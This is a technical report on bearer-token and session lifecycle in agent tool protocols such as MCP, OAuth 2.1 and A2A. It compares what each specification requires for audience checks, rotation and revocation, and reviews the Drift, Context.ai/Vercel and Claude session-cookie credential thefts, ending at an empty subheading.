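# Token and session lifecycle in agent tool protocols: preventing the replay of stolen bearer tokens

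## Bearer tokens, OAuth and how agents reach tools

An AI agent is a program in which a language model picks actions and ordinary software carries them out. Many of these actions, such as searching a mailbox or querying a company database, take place on someone else's computer. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that appeared in late 2024, gives agents a common way to call the tools that perform such actions. An MCP server is the service that offers the tools, and an MCP client is the part of the agent application that connects to the server and holds the credentials for it. The project counted nearly half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits when it released the current revision on 28 July 2026 (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

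Some MCP servers, such as those that only serve public documentation, accept requests from anyone. The rest must establish who is behind a request and what that person has agreed to. For this, MCP relies on OAuth, the framework that lets a budgeting service read someone's bank transactions without receiving their bank password. OAuth gives the client a token, a string of characters to attach to its requests. In MCP this is normally a bearer token, which the receiving server accepts from anyone who presents it, without proof of identity. Stack Overflow's *Is that allowed?*, a walk-through of an earlier MCP revision, compares a bearer token to a car key. Unlike stealing a key, though, copying a token leaves the owner's original in place and working. Replay is the use of such a copy by someone other than the token's rightful holder.

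### The parties to a grant

Before OAuth, people gave an application their password. The application had to store it, typically in clear text, and the password opened everything in the account. Nobody could cut off one application without changing the password for all of them. Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt (2026), in *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework*, the September draft of the standard that MCP builds on, divide the work among four roles instead:

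- The resource owner is the person or organisation that can permit access to the data.
- The client is the application that wants access.
- The authorization server asks the owner for consent, and issues, renews and revokes tokens.
- The resource server holds the data and accepts the tokens.

In MCP, the tool server is the resource server and the MCP client is the OAuth client. The authorization server can be part of the tool server or a separate service, such as a company's login system. The owner's permission is the grant, and one grant can produce a long series of tokens.

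OAuth clients are either confidential or public. A confidential client has its own credentials at the authorization server, usually a secret or a private key, and can protect them because it runs on a machine its operator controls. A public client has no such credentials. Desktop and command-line programs are usually public clients, since anyone who installs one can extract whatever secret the developer put in it. The sample registration document in Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* describes a public client, with "none" as its authentication method and return addresses that point to the user's own machine. A confidential client must authenticate when it renews a token, so a thief who wants to renew a stolen token also needs the client's credentials. If the token came from a public client, the thief can renew it with just the token and the client ID, which is not secret, unless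 the authorization server has added some further binding.

### One connection, from refusal to tool call

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* describes what happens when an agent tries to read files from a document server it has never contacted. The client sends a request with no token, and the server replies with HTTP status 401, "Unauthorized". A header in that reply usually gives the address of a metadata document and the permission the server requires, such as `files:read`. If the header gives no address, the client tries a short list of standard locations on the server. The client then fetches the document, which names at least one authorization server.

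The client then picks an authorization server and downloads its metadata, which contains the addresses for login and for tokens. The client must check that the issuer name in the metadata is identical to the one it used to find the metadata. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Server Discovery* (2026) gives the example of an attacker's site hosting metadata that names an honest issuer. A client that accepted this metadata would trust addresses the attacker had chosen.

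Next the client needs an ID at that authorization server. It may have one from an earlier registration. If not, the preferred method is now to use a web address as its ID. The authorization server fetches a description of the client from that address, including the locations to which the server may send the user back.

The user first becomes involved when the client opens a browser at the authorization server's login page. The client passes along its ID, the permissions it wants and the address of the MCP server it intends to call. The user logs in and approves the request on that page, so the client never receives the password. The authorization server then sends the browser back to the client with a temporary credential called an authorization code. The client exchanges this code for tokens over a direct connection to the authorization server, so the tokens never pass through the browser.

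The code does pass through the browser, though, and another program might intercept it. Proof Key for Code Exchange, or PKCE, makes an intercepted code useless to the interceptor. Before it opens the browser, the client generates a random string of 43 to 128 characters, the code verifier, and keeps it. Into the browser request it puts only a hash of that string:

```text
code_challenge = BASE64URL(SHA256(code_verifier))
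```

The authorization server stores the challenge with the code. To redeem the code, the client sends the verifier, and the server hashes it and compares the result with the challenge. Someone who steals the code cannot supply the verifier, even if they have also seen the challenge, because SHA-256 cannot practically be reversed and the recommended 32 random bytes are too many to guess. Hardt and colleagues add that a code should expire within ten minutes and can be exchanged for tokens only once. If a second valid request uses the same code, the server refuses it and should, if possible, revoke the tokens it issued the first time.

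Before the exchange, the client also compares the issuer name in the redirect, if there is one, with the name it recorded at the start. Without this check, a malicious authorization server could trick the client into handing over a code that a legitimate server had issued.

The exchange produces an access token, which the client sends with each request to the tool server. The authorization server may also issue a refresh token, which the client can later use to get new access tokens without asking the user again. In the OAuth draft's sample response, the access token lasts 3,600 seconds. The client repeats its original request with the access token attached, and this time the tool runs. PKCE protects only the authorization code and does not tie the access token to the client that obtained it.

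### What a copied header is worth

A call to a file-reading tool begins like this, with the token cut short as in the MCP documentation's own sample:

```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Authorization: Bearer eyJhbGciOiJIUzI1NiIs...
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: read_file
```

The second line is the only proof in the request, and nothing in the request depends on a secret that stays on the laptop. Anyone who pastes that line, with the full token, into a request from another machine gets the same answer from the server. The opening characters mark the token as a JSON Web Token, a format that holds details such as the audience and expiry time in text that anyone can decode, followed by a signature. The signature prevents a thief from altering the token, for example to extend its life, but not from using an exact copy. Repeated use of a token isn't a sign of theft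 either, because each MCP request is a separate HTTP POST, as the Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) describes, and the rightful client sends the same token every time.

Encryption in transit protects a token from eavesdroppers on the network between client and server, but the token is readable at both ends. The client has to store it between calls, and the server has to read it to check it and may also cache or log it. A gateway that decrypts traffic to route on the `Mcp-Method` header can see the Authorization header in the same request. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) warns that attackers who take tokens from client storage or from server caches and logs can make requests that look legitimate. Encryption does not prevent this, because an attacker can open a new HTTPS connection to the server, which presents a valid certificate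 as usual, and send the stolen token over it.

A token's scope and audience limit what a thief can do with it. The scope is the list of permissions that the token carries, so a thief who holds a token for `files:read` cannot delete anything. The audience is the server that the token is meant for, and no other server should accept it. The client names that server when it asks the authorization server for the token, and the named server checks the audience on every call. If a server skips this check, it may accept a token stolen from another service. The check does not prevent replay at the intended server, because the stolen copy has the right audience.

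A tool server often calls other services, and it needs a separate token for those calls. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* forbids "token passthrough", in which the server forwards the client's own token without checking it. One reason is that a thief with a stolen token could use such a server as a relay to steal data. Another is that the downstream service's logs may show the wrong identity, which makes later investigation harder.

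Six other controls reduce the chance of replay or the time it can last:

- Expiry sets a time after which the token stops working.
- Rotation replaces a refresh token with a new one each time the client uses it.
- Reuse detection treats the return of an already used refresh token as a sign of theft.
- Sender-constraining makes a token work only with proof that the sender holds a particular private key.
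- Introspection lets a resource server ask the authorization server whether a token is still valid.
- Revocation cancels a token or a whole grant before it expires.

### Four strings that are easy to mix up

Logs and configuration files of agent systems contain several kinds of long random-looking string, and they call for different handling when one leaks.

| String | Who issues it | Where the client sends it | Purpose |
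|---|---|---|---|
| Access token | Authorization server | Tool server, with every request | Shows that the client has permission |
| Refresh token | Authorization server | Authorization server only | Obtains new access tokens |
| Session ID | MCP server, in revisions before July 2026 | The same MCP server, in a header | Links requests to one connection |
| State handle | MCP server, in a tool's result | The same MCP server, as a tool argument | Finds stored state, such as a shopping cart |

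Access tokens and refresh tokens are credentials, while a session ID or state handle only identifies something. A stolen refresh token is usually worse than a stolen access token, because it lasts longer and can be used to get new access tokens, although tool servers don't accept it. The July revision removed sessions from the protocol, so session IDs remain only where the client and server use an older version. A server that needs to keep state between calls now returns a handle, which the model passes back as an argument. The handle therefore appears in the model's context and in any transcript of it. An access token doesn't need to appear there, because the client software puts it in the request header.

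If a server treats possession of one of these identifiers as proof of identity, anyone who learns or guesses another user's identifier can read or change that user's data, even if every token is safe.

### How agents differ from web applications

Most of this flow would be familiar to anyone who has built a "log in with" button. Tabata (2026) notes in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* that company systems have had offline access, delegated processing and background jobs for many years, and that MCP applies known mechanisms to them. However, agents use these mechanisms under conditions different enough to change the consequences of a theft.

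In an ordinary OAuth deployment, many applications depend on one authorization server. *MCP's Auth Hardening* (2026), published by Tigera, which sells a product for managing agent identities, points out that an MCP client instead talks to many servers, each perhaps with its own authorization server, and may discover them only while running. Tabata describes the same layout, and the MCP specification requires clients to keep separate tokens for each authorization server. One agent's token store can thus hold access to a user's mail, source code and customer records at the same time. Audience restriction confines each token to its own server, but it offers little protection when someone has copied the whole store.

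Agents also keep working after the user has left. In a web application, the user is normally at the screen when access expires and can log in again. An agent relies on its refresh token, and if that fails, the client can get new tokens only by restarting the OAuth flow. When the agent acts for a user, that flow normally needs a person at a browser, so an overnight job that loses its refresh token may stop until morning. This gives operators a reason to choose long token lifetimes, which also give a thief more time to use a stolen token. Software that acts on its own behalf can avoid the browser through OAuth's client credentials grant, which lets a client obtain a token with its own credentials, but the OAuth draft reserves this grant for confidential clients.

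An agent application may split a task among parallel workers that use the same stored tokens. In Tigera's example, two hundred agents behind one host share a single client identity, so a record of misuse can be traced to the client but not to the agent that made the call. Sharing tokens also makes theft harder to recognize, because two workers that present the same refresh token a moment apart can produce much the same pattern of requests as a client and a thief. Hardt and colleagues note that even in a real theft, the authorization server cannot determine which party sent the invalid token.

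### Local servers

An MCP server can also run on the user's own machine. Under the stdio transport described in the Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026), the client starts the server as a subprocess and exchanges messages with it over standard input and output. These messages don't travel over HTTP, so there is no 401 reply or Authorization header, and the server takes its credentials from the environment instead. Typically the user puts an API key in an environment variable, and the server reads the key at startup and uses it to call the service behind the tool.

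A plain API key is much simpler to set up because it skips the OAuth flow, including the consent screen, the audience check and the refresh token. The service behind the tool determines what the key can access and how long it lasts. Like a bearer token, the key works for whoever holds it, so anyone who copies the configuration file that contains it can use it.

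## What the protocols require and what they leave to the implementer

MCP has almost no rules for the API keys of local servers. Its rules for servers that agents reach over HTTP are much more extensive and specify in detail how a client obtains a token, but they include far less about how long the token should last, how to revoke it, or whether a stolen copy works.

Specifications of this kind use capitalised words to show how binding each rule is. MUST marks an absolute requirement. SHOULD marks a rule that an implementer may depart from for a good reason, after weighing the consequences. MAY and OPTIONAL leave the choice to the implementer. A server that does not follow a SHOULD rule can therefore still claim to comply.

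### Four MCP revisions and A2A

The table compares four revisions of MCP with version 1.0 of Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol Google introduced in April 2025 for agents that hand tasks to one another. "None" means MCP's own authorization text has no general rule on that control, although OAuth may supply one.

| Control | MCP, March 2025 | MCP, June 2025 | MCP, November 2025 | MCP, July 2026 | A2A 1.0 |
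|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorization at all | OPTIONAL | OPTIONAL | OPTIONAL | OPTIONAL | MUST authenticate as declared |
| Audience check | None | MUST | MUST | MUST | Depends on scheme |
| Limited access-token lifetime | SHOULD | SHOULD | SHOULD | SHOULD | Depends on scheme |
| Refresh-token rotation | SHOULD | MUST for public clients | MUST for public clients | MUST for public clients | Depends on scheme |
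| Revocation | None | None | None | None | Depends on scheme |
| Introspection | None | None | None | None | Depends on scheme |
| Sender-constraining | None | None | None | None | Depends on scheme |

MCP added authorization in March 2025 (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*, 2025). That first version recommended, with a SHOULD, that servers enforce token expiry and rotation, but did not require it (Model Context Protocol, 2025). Its strictest lifecycle rules applied only when the MCP server sent the user to a third-party login service and then issued its own token. The server had to check the status of the third-party token before honouring its own, and had to "implement appropriate token lifecycle management", which the specification did not define. The June revision removed these rules, including the only one in any of the four revisions that resembled a revocation check.

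The June text of Model Context Protocol (2025) also introduced MCP's two strongest token rules: servers must check the audience of each token, and authorization servers must rotate the refresh tokens of public clients. It also required clients to name the intended server whenever they request a token. According to the change list from Model Context Protocol (2025), this last rule is meant to prevent malicious servers from obtaining access tokens. Suppose a malicious MCP server directs a client to the authorization server of a legitimate service. The user recognises the login page and approves, and the client sends the new token to the malicious server, which can then use it at the legitimate service. If the token carries the malicious server's address as its audience, the legitimate service will reject it.

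The November 2025 and July 2026 revisions of the Model Context Protocol kept the June 2025 rules on token lifetime, rotation and audience. But a server that still runs the March 2025 version can comply with it without explicitly checking a token's audience.

Most of the A2A column depends on which authentication scheme each agent's operator chooses. An A2A agent publishes an Agent Card, a machine-readable description of its abilities and the credentials it accepts. AI Era's *A2A Protocol*, a third-party summary of version 1.0, quotes a rule that servers must authenticate every request according to the requirements in their card. The card can require an API key, OAuth, mutual TLS (in which both sides present certificates) or another web scheme. An operator who picks OAuth can use all the controls in the table, whereas a plain API key has no refresh token to rotate and usually no audience to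 check. Version 0.2.1 of the A2A specification also left obtaining credentials outside the protocol. The column's entries below the first row are inferences from what the protocol leaves open.

As specified, A2A is stricter than MCP about requiring authentication but less strict about what counts as a credential. Operators also need to know which version a client uses, because a request without a version header counts as version 0.3 (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). An agent that supports both 0.3 and a later version may therefore be serving some clients under the older rules.

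### The July 2026 position

Authorization is OPTIONAL in the current revision of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and HTTP implementations that support it SHOULD conform to the authorization specification. Every MUST in that specification therefore applies only to implementers who choose to follow it. A remote server that accepts a permanent API key in a custom header departs only from a SHOULD. A buyer who sees "MCP-compliant" on a product page therefore can't tell how the server handles tokens, and has to ask whether it follows the authorization specification.

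A server that follows the authorization specification MUST reject any token that was not issued for it. The client MUST name the server in its token request, even if the authorization server ignores the field. If the authorization server ignores it and gives every token the same general audience, the tool server has to confirm some other way that a token was meant for it, or refuse the token. A correct audience check therefore depends partly on the authorization server, which may be outside the control of both the client and the tool server.

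The rules on lifetime and rotation apply only to the authorization server. It SHOULD issue short-lived access tokens, but the text doesn't specify how short. It MUST rotate refresh tokens for public clients, but the text sets no such rule for confidential clients. A new section on refresh tokens is addressed to clients and tool servers. Clients MUST keep refresh tokens confidential and MUST NOT assume that they will receive one. The section sets no maximum lifetime and includes no step for revoking a token when the user disconnects a server.

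The same specification puts the implementation of authorization servers out of scope, so a company that runs an MCP server behind a commercial login service has to accept that service's rotation policy. The client cannot learn this policy in advance. It can check in advance for PKCE, which protects authorization codes. The July security rules from Model Context Protocol require the client to look for a PKCE entry in the authorization server's metadata and to refuse to continue if the entry is missing. With rotation, the client finds out only at the first renewal whether it will receive a new refresh token, and even then it cannot tell whether the old one still works without trying it.

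MCP's list of underlying standards grew from five entries in November to ten in July. It still omits the standards for revocation (RFC 7009), introspection (RFC 7662) and DPoP, which binds a token to a private key (RFC 9449), and the July rules contain no requirements on any of the three. The list alone would not establish this, since the November text required RFC 8707, the standard for naming the intended server, without listing it.

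The main authorization changes in Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* for July are the issuer check, separate credentials for each issuer and the move away from automatic client registration. They make it harder to trick a client while it obtains tokens, but a thief who has already copied an access token can use it just as before. Optional extensions could add further controls, though a client cannot assume that a newly discovered server supports them.

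### What arrives through OAuth 2.1

MCP also requires authorization servers to implement OAuth 2.1 and implementers to follow OAuth 2.1's security section. This brings in many rules that MCP does not repeat, each at its original strength, so a SHOULD in OAuth is still a SHOULD for MCP. The table compares MCP's own text with the September 2026 draft of OAuth 2.1 (Hardt et al.). The last column covers RFC 9700, *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security* (Lodderstedt, Bradley et al., 2025), which is the security guide for the existing version of OAuth.

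| Control | MCP, July 2026 | OAuth 2.1, draft 16 | RFC 9700 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audience | Tool server MUST check | Tokens SHOULD be limited to certain servers; other servers MUST refuse them | Same as OAuth 2.1 |
| Access-token lifetime | SHOULD be short | SHOULD be short; resource server MUST check expiry | Presents short lifetimes as a benefit of refresh tokens |
| Refresh tokens of public clients | MUST rotate | MUST rotate or bind to a key | MUST rotate or bind to a key |
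| Unused refresh tokens | No rule | SHOULD expire | SHOULD expire |
| Sender-constrained access tokens | No rule | SHOULD | SHOULD |
| Revoking refresh tokens after logout or password change | No rule | MAY | MAY |

DPoP thus does apply to MCP, as one of the methods that authorization and resource servers SHOULD use to tie access tokens to their holder. The OAuth draft only lists the revocation and introspection standards in an appendix of extensions and requires neither. Its one firm rule about cancelled access is that the authorization server MUST check at every renewal that the underlying grant is still active.

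For public clients, OAuth lets the authorization server either rotate refresh tokens or bind them to a key, whereas MCP requires rotation and cites the OAuth passage that contains the choice. Under a literal reading, a service that binds refresh tokens without rotating them satisfies OAuth but violates MCP. MCP's citation of that passage could support a looser reading, but an operator can avoid the dispute by doing both. The OAuth draft introduces the choice as a SHOULD but repeats it a page later as a MUST.

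OAuth 2.1 is still an Internet-Draft, a working document that lapses after six months and that the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) asks people to cite only as "work in progress". Draft 16 is dated 3 September 2026, and the working group planned to submit the text in December to the steering group that approves standards. MCP's July revision links mostly to draft 13 and once to draft 14. Changes since draft 13 include removing a weak form of PKCE and requiring authorization servers to identify themselves in every response, which is still a SHOULD in MCP. The drafts' change history has no entry on token lifetime or rotation, so draft 13 probably treats the controls in the table the same way as draft 16.

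RFC 9700 is a finished document that the IETF approved in January 2025. MCP's list of standards omits it, although OAuth 2.1 incorporates its recommendations. Anyone who needs a stable text for a contract or an audit can cite it for most of the same token rules.

RFC 9700 (Lodderstedt and colleagues) requires the authorization server to decide, based on a risk assessment, whether to issue refresh tokens to a client, while the OAuth 2.1 draft leaves this to the server's discretion. The draft is stricter when a used refresh token is presented again, because the server then revokes the whole grant, whereas RFC 9700 mentions revoking only the active refresh token. RFC 9700 may also change, since *Updates to OAuth 2.0 Security Best Current Practice* (Würtele, Hosseyni and colleagues, 2026) proposes additions for threats discovered since it was published.

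### What the comparative studies examined

Researchers have begun to compare the security of agent protocols, but the comparisons cover token lifetime in less detail than their scope suggests. Louck, Stulman and Dvir (2025), in *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols*, tested CORAL, which combines agent messaging with blockchain payments, and the Agent Communication Protocol (ACP), a simpler design based on ordinary web requests. They assessed A2A from the literature. Their description of A2A mentions bearer tokens and short-lived JSON Web Tokens, but the protocol does not guarantee them. Version 1.0, released in March 2026, after the paper, also accepts API keys, so whether credentials are short-lived depends on the deployment.

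The tests are more useful for showing what happens when a protocol makes its protections optional. ACP lets an operator decide whether to enforce signatures on parts of a message. In configurations that did not enforce them strictly, Louck and colleagues found failures of message integrity and were able to extract data. This supports the case for mandatory controls, but the signatures protect messages, so the result applies to tokens only by analogy. CORAL had the stronger design on paper, but its public implementation failed to authenticate and authorize users properly at one of its gateways. Neither result shows how often operators choose weak settings.

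Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues (2026), in *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols*, cover MCP, A2A and two less common protocols, Agora and the Agent Network Protocol. They worked mainly from the protocols' architecture and documentation, identified twelve protocol-level risks, and used expert judgement to rate likelihood and impact for the creation, operation and update of a system. Their one experiment, on MCP, measured how often a client connected to several servers ran a tool from the wrong provider, but did not measure how long tokens live or whether a stolen one still works. They also describe earlier proposals by Louck's group for protecting sensitive data in A2A as largely conceptual.

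Findings of this kind go out of date quickly. MCP's March 2025 text had no explicit audience rule, but three months later the specification included one.

WorkOS (2026), which sells login and authorization software, says implementations still widely omit the audience check and the naming of the intended server, more than a year after both became mandatory. This is a vendor's general observation and gives no failure rate. Counting the servers that use OAuth would not give one either, because a server can have a working OAuth login and still accept a token meant for another service. The count would also have to exclude local servers, which skip the OAuth flow.

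### Should MCP leave token lifecycles to OAuth?

A defender of the current text can argue that a tool protocol should not set token lifetimes, because the authorization server knows who the user is, what kind of client is asking and how sensitive the data are. Hardt and colleagues give the example of a server that issues shorter-lived tokens to a client that registered itself automatically than to one whose developer it has verified. A single lifetime in the MCP specification would prevent that distinction. Rules copied from OAuth also become outdated, as MCP's links to draft 13 already have. More rules would also mean more work, and Model Context Protocol (2026) reports in its July announcement that implementers already spend most of their integration time on authorization. Since authorization is optional, some might omit it if the specification added requirements.

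This is a good case against a fixed lifetime, but a weaker one against requiring revocation checks. Suppose a thief copies an access token at ten o'clock, an hour before it expires. At five past ten the user notices and withdraws the client's permission. The authorization server cancels the grant and refuses further renewal, as OAuth requires. The tool server, however, validates tokens without contacting the authorization server. The token has a valid signature, the right audience and time left, so the tool server accepts it from the thief until eleven. OAuth's error code for invalid tokens covers revoked ones, but no rule requires the tool server to find out whether a token has been revoked. Every party has therefore met every MUST. If the token had lasted a day, the thief could have used it until the next morning, and the only relevant rule on its lifetime would have been a SHOULD that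 sets no maximum.

OAuth does not close this gap either. The OAuth draft puts the interaction between authorization server and resource server outside its scope and suggests that the two might share a database, use introspection or rely on signed tokens. When one company runs both servers, its engineers can agree on a method among themselves. But MCP clients may connect to servers they have only just discovered, whose operators may have chosen an outside login service. In that case the method has to be agreed in advance, and a shared protocol is the obvious place to specify it.

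MCP has already done this for other controls by narrowing OAuth's choice on refresh tokens and making clients refuse authorization servers that do not advertise PKCE. The same method would work for revocation, since the metadata standard that MCP uses has an optional field for the address of a revocation endpoint. MCP could require authorization servers to publish that address and clients to use it when a user disconnects a server. These rules would not set a token lifetime, and they would stop the thief in the example before eleven only if the tool server also had some way to learn that the token had been revoked.

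The authorization server also has no information about when the agent's work is finished. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) points out that nothing in the OAuth flow ties a token's authority to the aim or lifecycle of a task. AGNTCY has an interest in this argument because it develops an identity system meant to fill the gap, but the observation is correct for the flow that MCP uses. A token issued for a ten-minute job remains valid after the job ends, until it expires or someone revokes it. Only the agent application can report that the job is over, and MCP does not require it to.

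The better division, then, is for the authorization server to choose the values and for the protocol to specify the messages and duties that let separate operators act on them. MCP could introduce such duties gradually, as a SHOULD first, much as it plans to do with issuer identification. Until it does, whoever runs the tool server and whoever runs the authorization server have to settle several points themselves:

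- the maximum lifetime of an access token, in minutes, for each kind of client
- which clients receive refresh tokens, and how long an unused one lasts
- how soon after revocation the tool server must stop accepting an access token
- whether tokens are bound to a key, and what the tool server does with a client that cannot supply the proof

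## How stolen agent tokens have been used: three incidents

Three thefts from 2025 and 2026 give an idea of how long a stolen credential can stay useful. In August 2025 an attacker used tokens held by Drift, an AI chat agent, to copy records from its customers' Salesforce accounts. In spring 2026 a token taken from Context.ai, a small maker of AI office software, gave an attacker a way into the hosting company Vercel. Late that August, Anthropic warned some users of its Claude assistant that thieves were using their login sessions. The public accounts don't describe a flaw in MCP or any other tool protocol. The attackers had copies of valid credentials, and the services accepted them as designed.

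### Drift, August 2025

Drift, a product of the sales-software company Salesloft, is a chatbot for business websites. A business can connect it to other systems, such as Salesforce, where many companies keep customer records, sales and support cases. Drift then holds OAuth tokens for those systems so that it can work without an employee logging in. Salesloft's store of these tokens therefore gave access to the data of hundreds of companies.

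Salesloft reported in September 2025 that an intruder had been in its GitHub account between March and June, and had then taken the tokens from Drift's Amazon cloud environment. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), an advisory from Google's threat-intelligence group, reports that the attacker was using them by 8 August. Some queries only counted a company's accounts, sales opportunities, users and support cases. Others fetched the records themselves, in one example up to 10,000 cases at once. The attacker then searched the copied data for more credentials, including passwords, Amazon Web Services (AWS) keys and tokens for Snowflake, a data-storage service. Google said over 700 organisations were potentially affected.

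The delay between the first known misuse and revocation differed between Drift's two affected integrations:

| Integration | First known misuse | Revocation | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salesforce | 8 August | 20 August | 12 days |
| Drift Email, for Google Workspace | 9 August | By 28 August | At most 19 days |

The attacker was still active in Salesforce on 18 August, two days before Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's access and refresh tokens there. The mail tokens stayed valid longer, apparently because the theft at first seemed to affect only Salesforce. The advisory of 26 August still repeated Salesloft's indication that customers without a Salesforce connection were safe. On 28 August, Google confirmed that the attacker had also opened mail in a very small number of Workspace accounts, and it told customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as compromised.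 In the same update, Google said that the mail tokens had been revoked but not when, so they may have worked for up to 19 days after 9 August, the only date it gives for their misuse. If Salesloft had asked every connected service to revoke Drift's tokens on 20 August, the mail tokens might have stopped working eight days earlier, but still too late to prevent the misuse on 9 August.

Short-lived access tokens alone would not have stopped the Salesforce theft if the attacker also had refresh tokens. If each access token had lasted an hour, a thief with the refresh token could have obtained a new one about 240 times between 8 and 18 August, instead of losing access within the hour. If Drift was a confidential client, renewal would also have required its client credentials. An intruder in the same cloud environment as Drift's software could plausibly have copied those along with the refresh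 tokens, because the software needed both to renew tokens itself. Larsen and colleagues don't say whether the attacker renewed any tokens. They advise customers to set session timeouts in Salesforce, which limit how long a stolen session lasts but don't cancel the refresh token.

Restricting network addresses looks more promising. The advisory lists 20 addresses linked to the attack, of which 18 were exit nodes of Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. If Salesforce had accepted Drift's tokens only from Drift's servers, it would have refused requests from Tor. But an intruder who still had access to Drift's cloud environment might have been able to send the requests from there. Binding the tokens to a private key would have had a similar weakness if Drift had stored the key with them.

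Customers could have limited the loss by restricting the agent's permissions. A chat agent that looks for sales leads may not need to read old support cases, and a connection without that permission could not have exported them. Customers also had some chance of noticing the theft, because the logs survived after the attacker deleted the query jobs, and one of the programs used the name "Salesforce-Multi-Org-Fetcher/1.0". The advisory does not say who first noticed the theft.

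### Context.ai and Vercel, 2026

In June 2025, Context.ai released an office suite whose AI agents could act in a user's other applications. Vercel was not a customer, but at least one Vercel employee signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions on Vercel's Google Workspace, according to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026). An attacker later used a token from this grant to get into Vercel's systems.

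Context.ai issued that statement on 19 April 2026, the day Vercel (2026) began publishing its own bulletin. Other details come from Help Net Security's *Vercel breached via compromised third-party AI tool* (2026), which reports findings from the security companies Hudson Rock and Nudge Security, and from Trend Micro's *The Vercel Breach* (2026), which reconstructs the attack step by step. The table gives the source of each date.

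| Date in 2026 | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| February | Malware infects a Context.ai employee's computer | Hudson Rock, in Help Net Security |
| March | Context.ai finds an intruder in its AWS environment and later closes the environment | *Security Update* |
| Before that closure | The intruder takes users' OAuth tokens | *Security Update*, which calls this likely |
| 27 March | Context.ai's browser extension disappears from the Chrome store | Nudge Security, in Help Net Security |
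| No date given | The intruder enters the employee's Google account and then Vercel's systems | Both companies |
| 10 April | OpenAI warns a Vercel customer about a leaked API key | One customer, in Trend Micro |
| 19 April | Vercel and Context.ai disclose the theft | Both companies |
| 16 October | Vercel closes the incident | Vercel |

Context.ai had noticed the intrusion in March, hired the security firm CrowdStrike and informed one customer it believed was affected. It learned about the stolen tokens only in April, with the help of information from Vercel, between 19 and 49 days later depending on when in March it found the intruder. Closing the AWS environment did not cancel the tokens, because Google had issued them and was responsible for validating them. A copied token would have worked from any computer until someone revoked it at Google.

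Context.ai might have kept the attacker out of Vercel by revoking every user's grant when it found the intruder, depending on when the attacker first used the token. Trend Micro dates the first use to March and marks it as confirmed, but neither company's statement gives a date for it or for any revocation of the token. The delay before revocation therefore can't be calculated, as it can for Drift.

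Vercel describes the next steps only in outline. The attacker went from the employee's Google account to the employee's Vercel account, then into one of Vercel's environments, and read customers' environment variables there. These are settings that a hosted program reads when it runs, and they often include API keys and database passwords. Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, said the company encrypts all of them in storage. The attacker decrypted variables that customers had not marked as "sensitive", a setting that prevents anyone from reading a variable back later. Encrypting these variables in storage did not protect them once the attacker could use the system that decrypts them.

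How the intruder first got into Context.ai is less certain. Hudson Rock, which studies data stolen by malware, found that Lumma had infected the computer of a Context.ai employee who was looking for Roblox cheats. Lumma is an infostealer, malware that copies saved passwords, cookies and keys and sends them to its operator. The stolen data included Google Workspace credentials and logins for several developer tools. The intruder could plausibly have used these to get in, but Hudson Rock only inferred that the infection led to the March intrusion. Trend Micro lists the infection as confirmed and cites Context.ai among its sources, but Context.ai's statement of 19 April doesn't mention an infected computer. Help Net Security noted on 21 April that Context.ai had updated its advisory without explaining the initial access.

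Trend Micro also corrected its first version, which dated the initial compromise to June 2024 and so implied that the attackers went undetected for 22 months instead of about two. The warning of 10 April needs similar caution. The customer said the key had never existed outside Vercel. If so, at least one stolen key was in circulation nine days before the disclosure, but this does not show that Vercel knew.

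Vercel could have prevented the grant without knowing anything about Context.ai's security. By default, Google Workspace lets employees connect any third-party application to data that the administrator has not restricted, according to Google's administrator documentation. This default allowed one person's trial of an AI product to put Vercel's systems at risk. An administrator can change the default for unknown applications, or restrict a service such as Gmail. After a service restriction, applications that the administrator has not marked as trusted stop working and Google revokes their tokens. Employees then have to wait for approval of new tools, which is presumably one reason companies keep the default.

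Wiz's *Context.ai OAuth Token Compromise* calls the case a double supply-chain attack because the attacker went through Context.ai to reach Vercel, and then through Vercel to reach its customers. Vercel warned those customers that deleting a project or an account would not cancel the keys it contained, so they had to replace each key before deleting anything.

### Claude session cookies, August 2026

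When someone logs in to a website, the site usually stores a session cookie in the browser, which sends it back with every later request. Anyone with a copy of the cookie can use the account without entering the password or passing two-factor authentication, because the user has already done both. This makes the cookie a bearer credential, although it is not an OAuth token and MCP has no rules for it.

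Anthropic told affected users about the thefts by email in the last week of August 2026. Notebookcheck found no public statement at the time, and the press worked from copies of the email that recipients had posted. Malwarebytes' *Infostealers are hijacking Claude accounts at users' expense* (2026) quotes the longest passage, in which Anthropic writes that its systems had detected someone using stolen sessions to consume users' paid allowance. Users could also have noticed, because their limits seemed to refill and then drain while they weren't using Claude.

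Infostealers stole the cookies. The email lists Vidar, Lumma, StealC, RedLine and Acreed on Windows, and Atomic Stealer on a small number of Macs (quoted in Zorz, 2026, *Anthropic locks out Claude users after infostealers hijack login sessions*). None of them targeted Claude specifically. Anthropic believes that someone later picked the Claude sessions out of a much larger collection of stolen data (Kovacs, *Anthropic Warns Claude Users of Infostealer Malware Infections*). Anthropic also tells recipients that their computer may have been infected "for some time" (quoted in Paganini, 2026, *Infostealers Are Hijacking Claude Sessions and Draining Subscriptions*). The date of the thefts and the length of the misuse are not public.

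Anthropic signed the affected users out, which ended the stolen sessions. It also removed their saved payment cards and refunded the charges it identified as unauthorised. Subscribers can buy extra usage, so if a user had turned on automatic top-ups, a thief who used up the account's existing balance could have triggered new charges to the card. Anthropic told users to remove the malware before logging in again, because it could copy the new session too.

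#### What the connected accounts added

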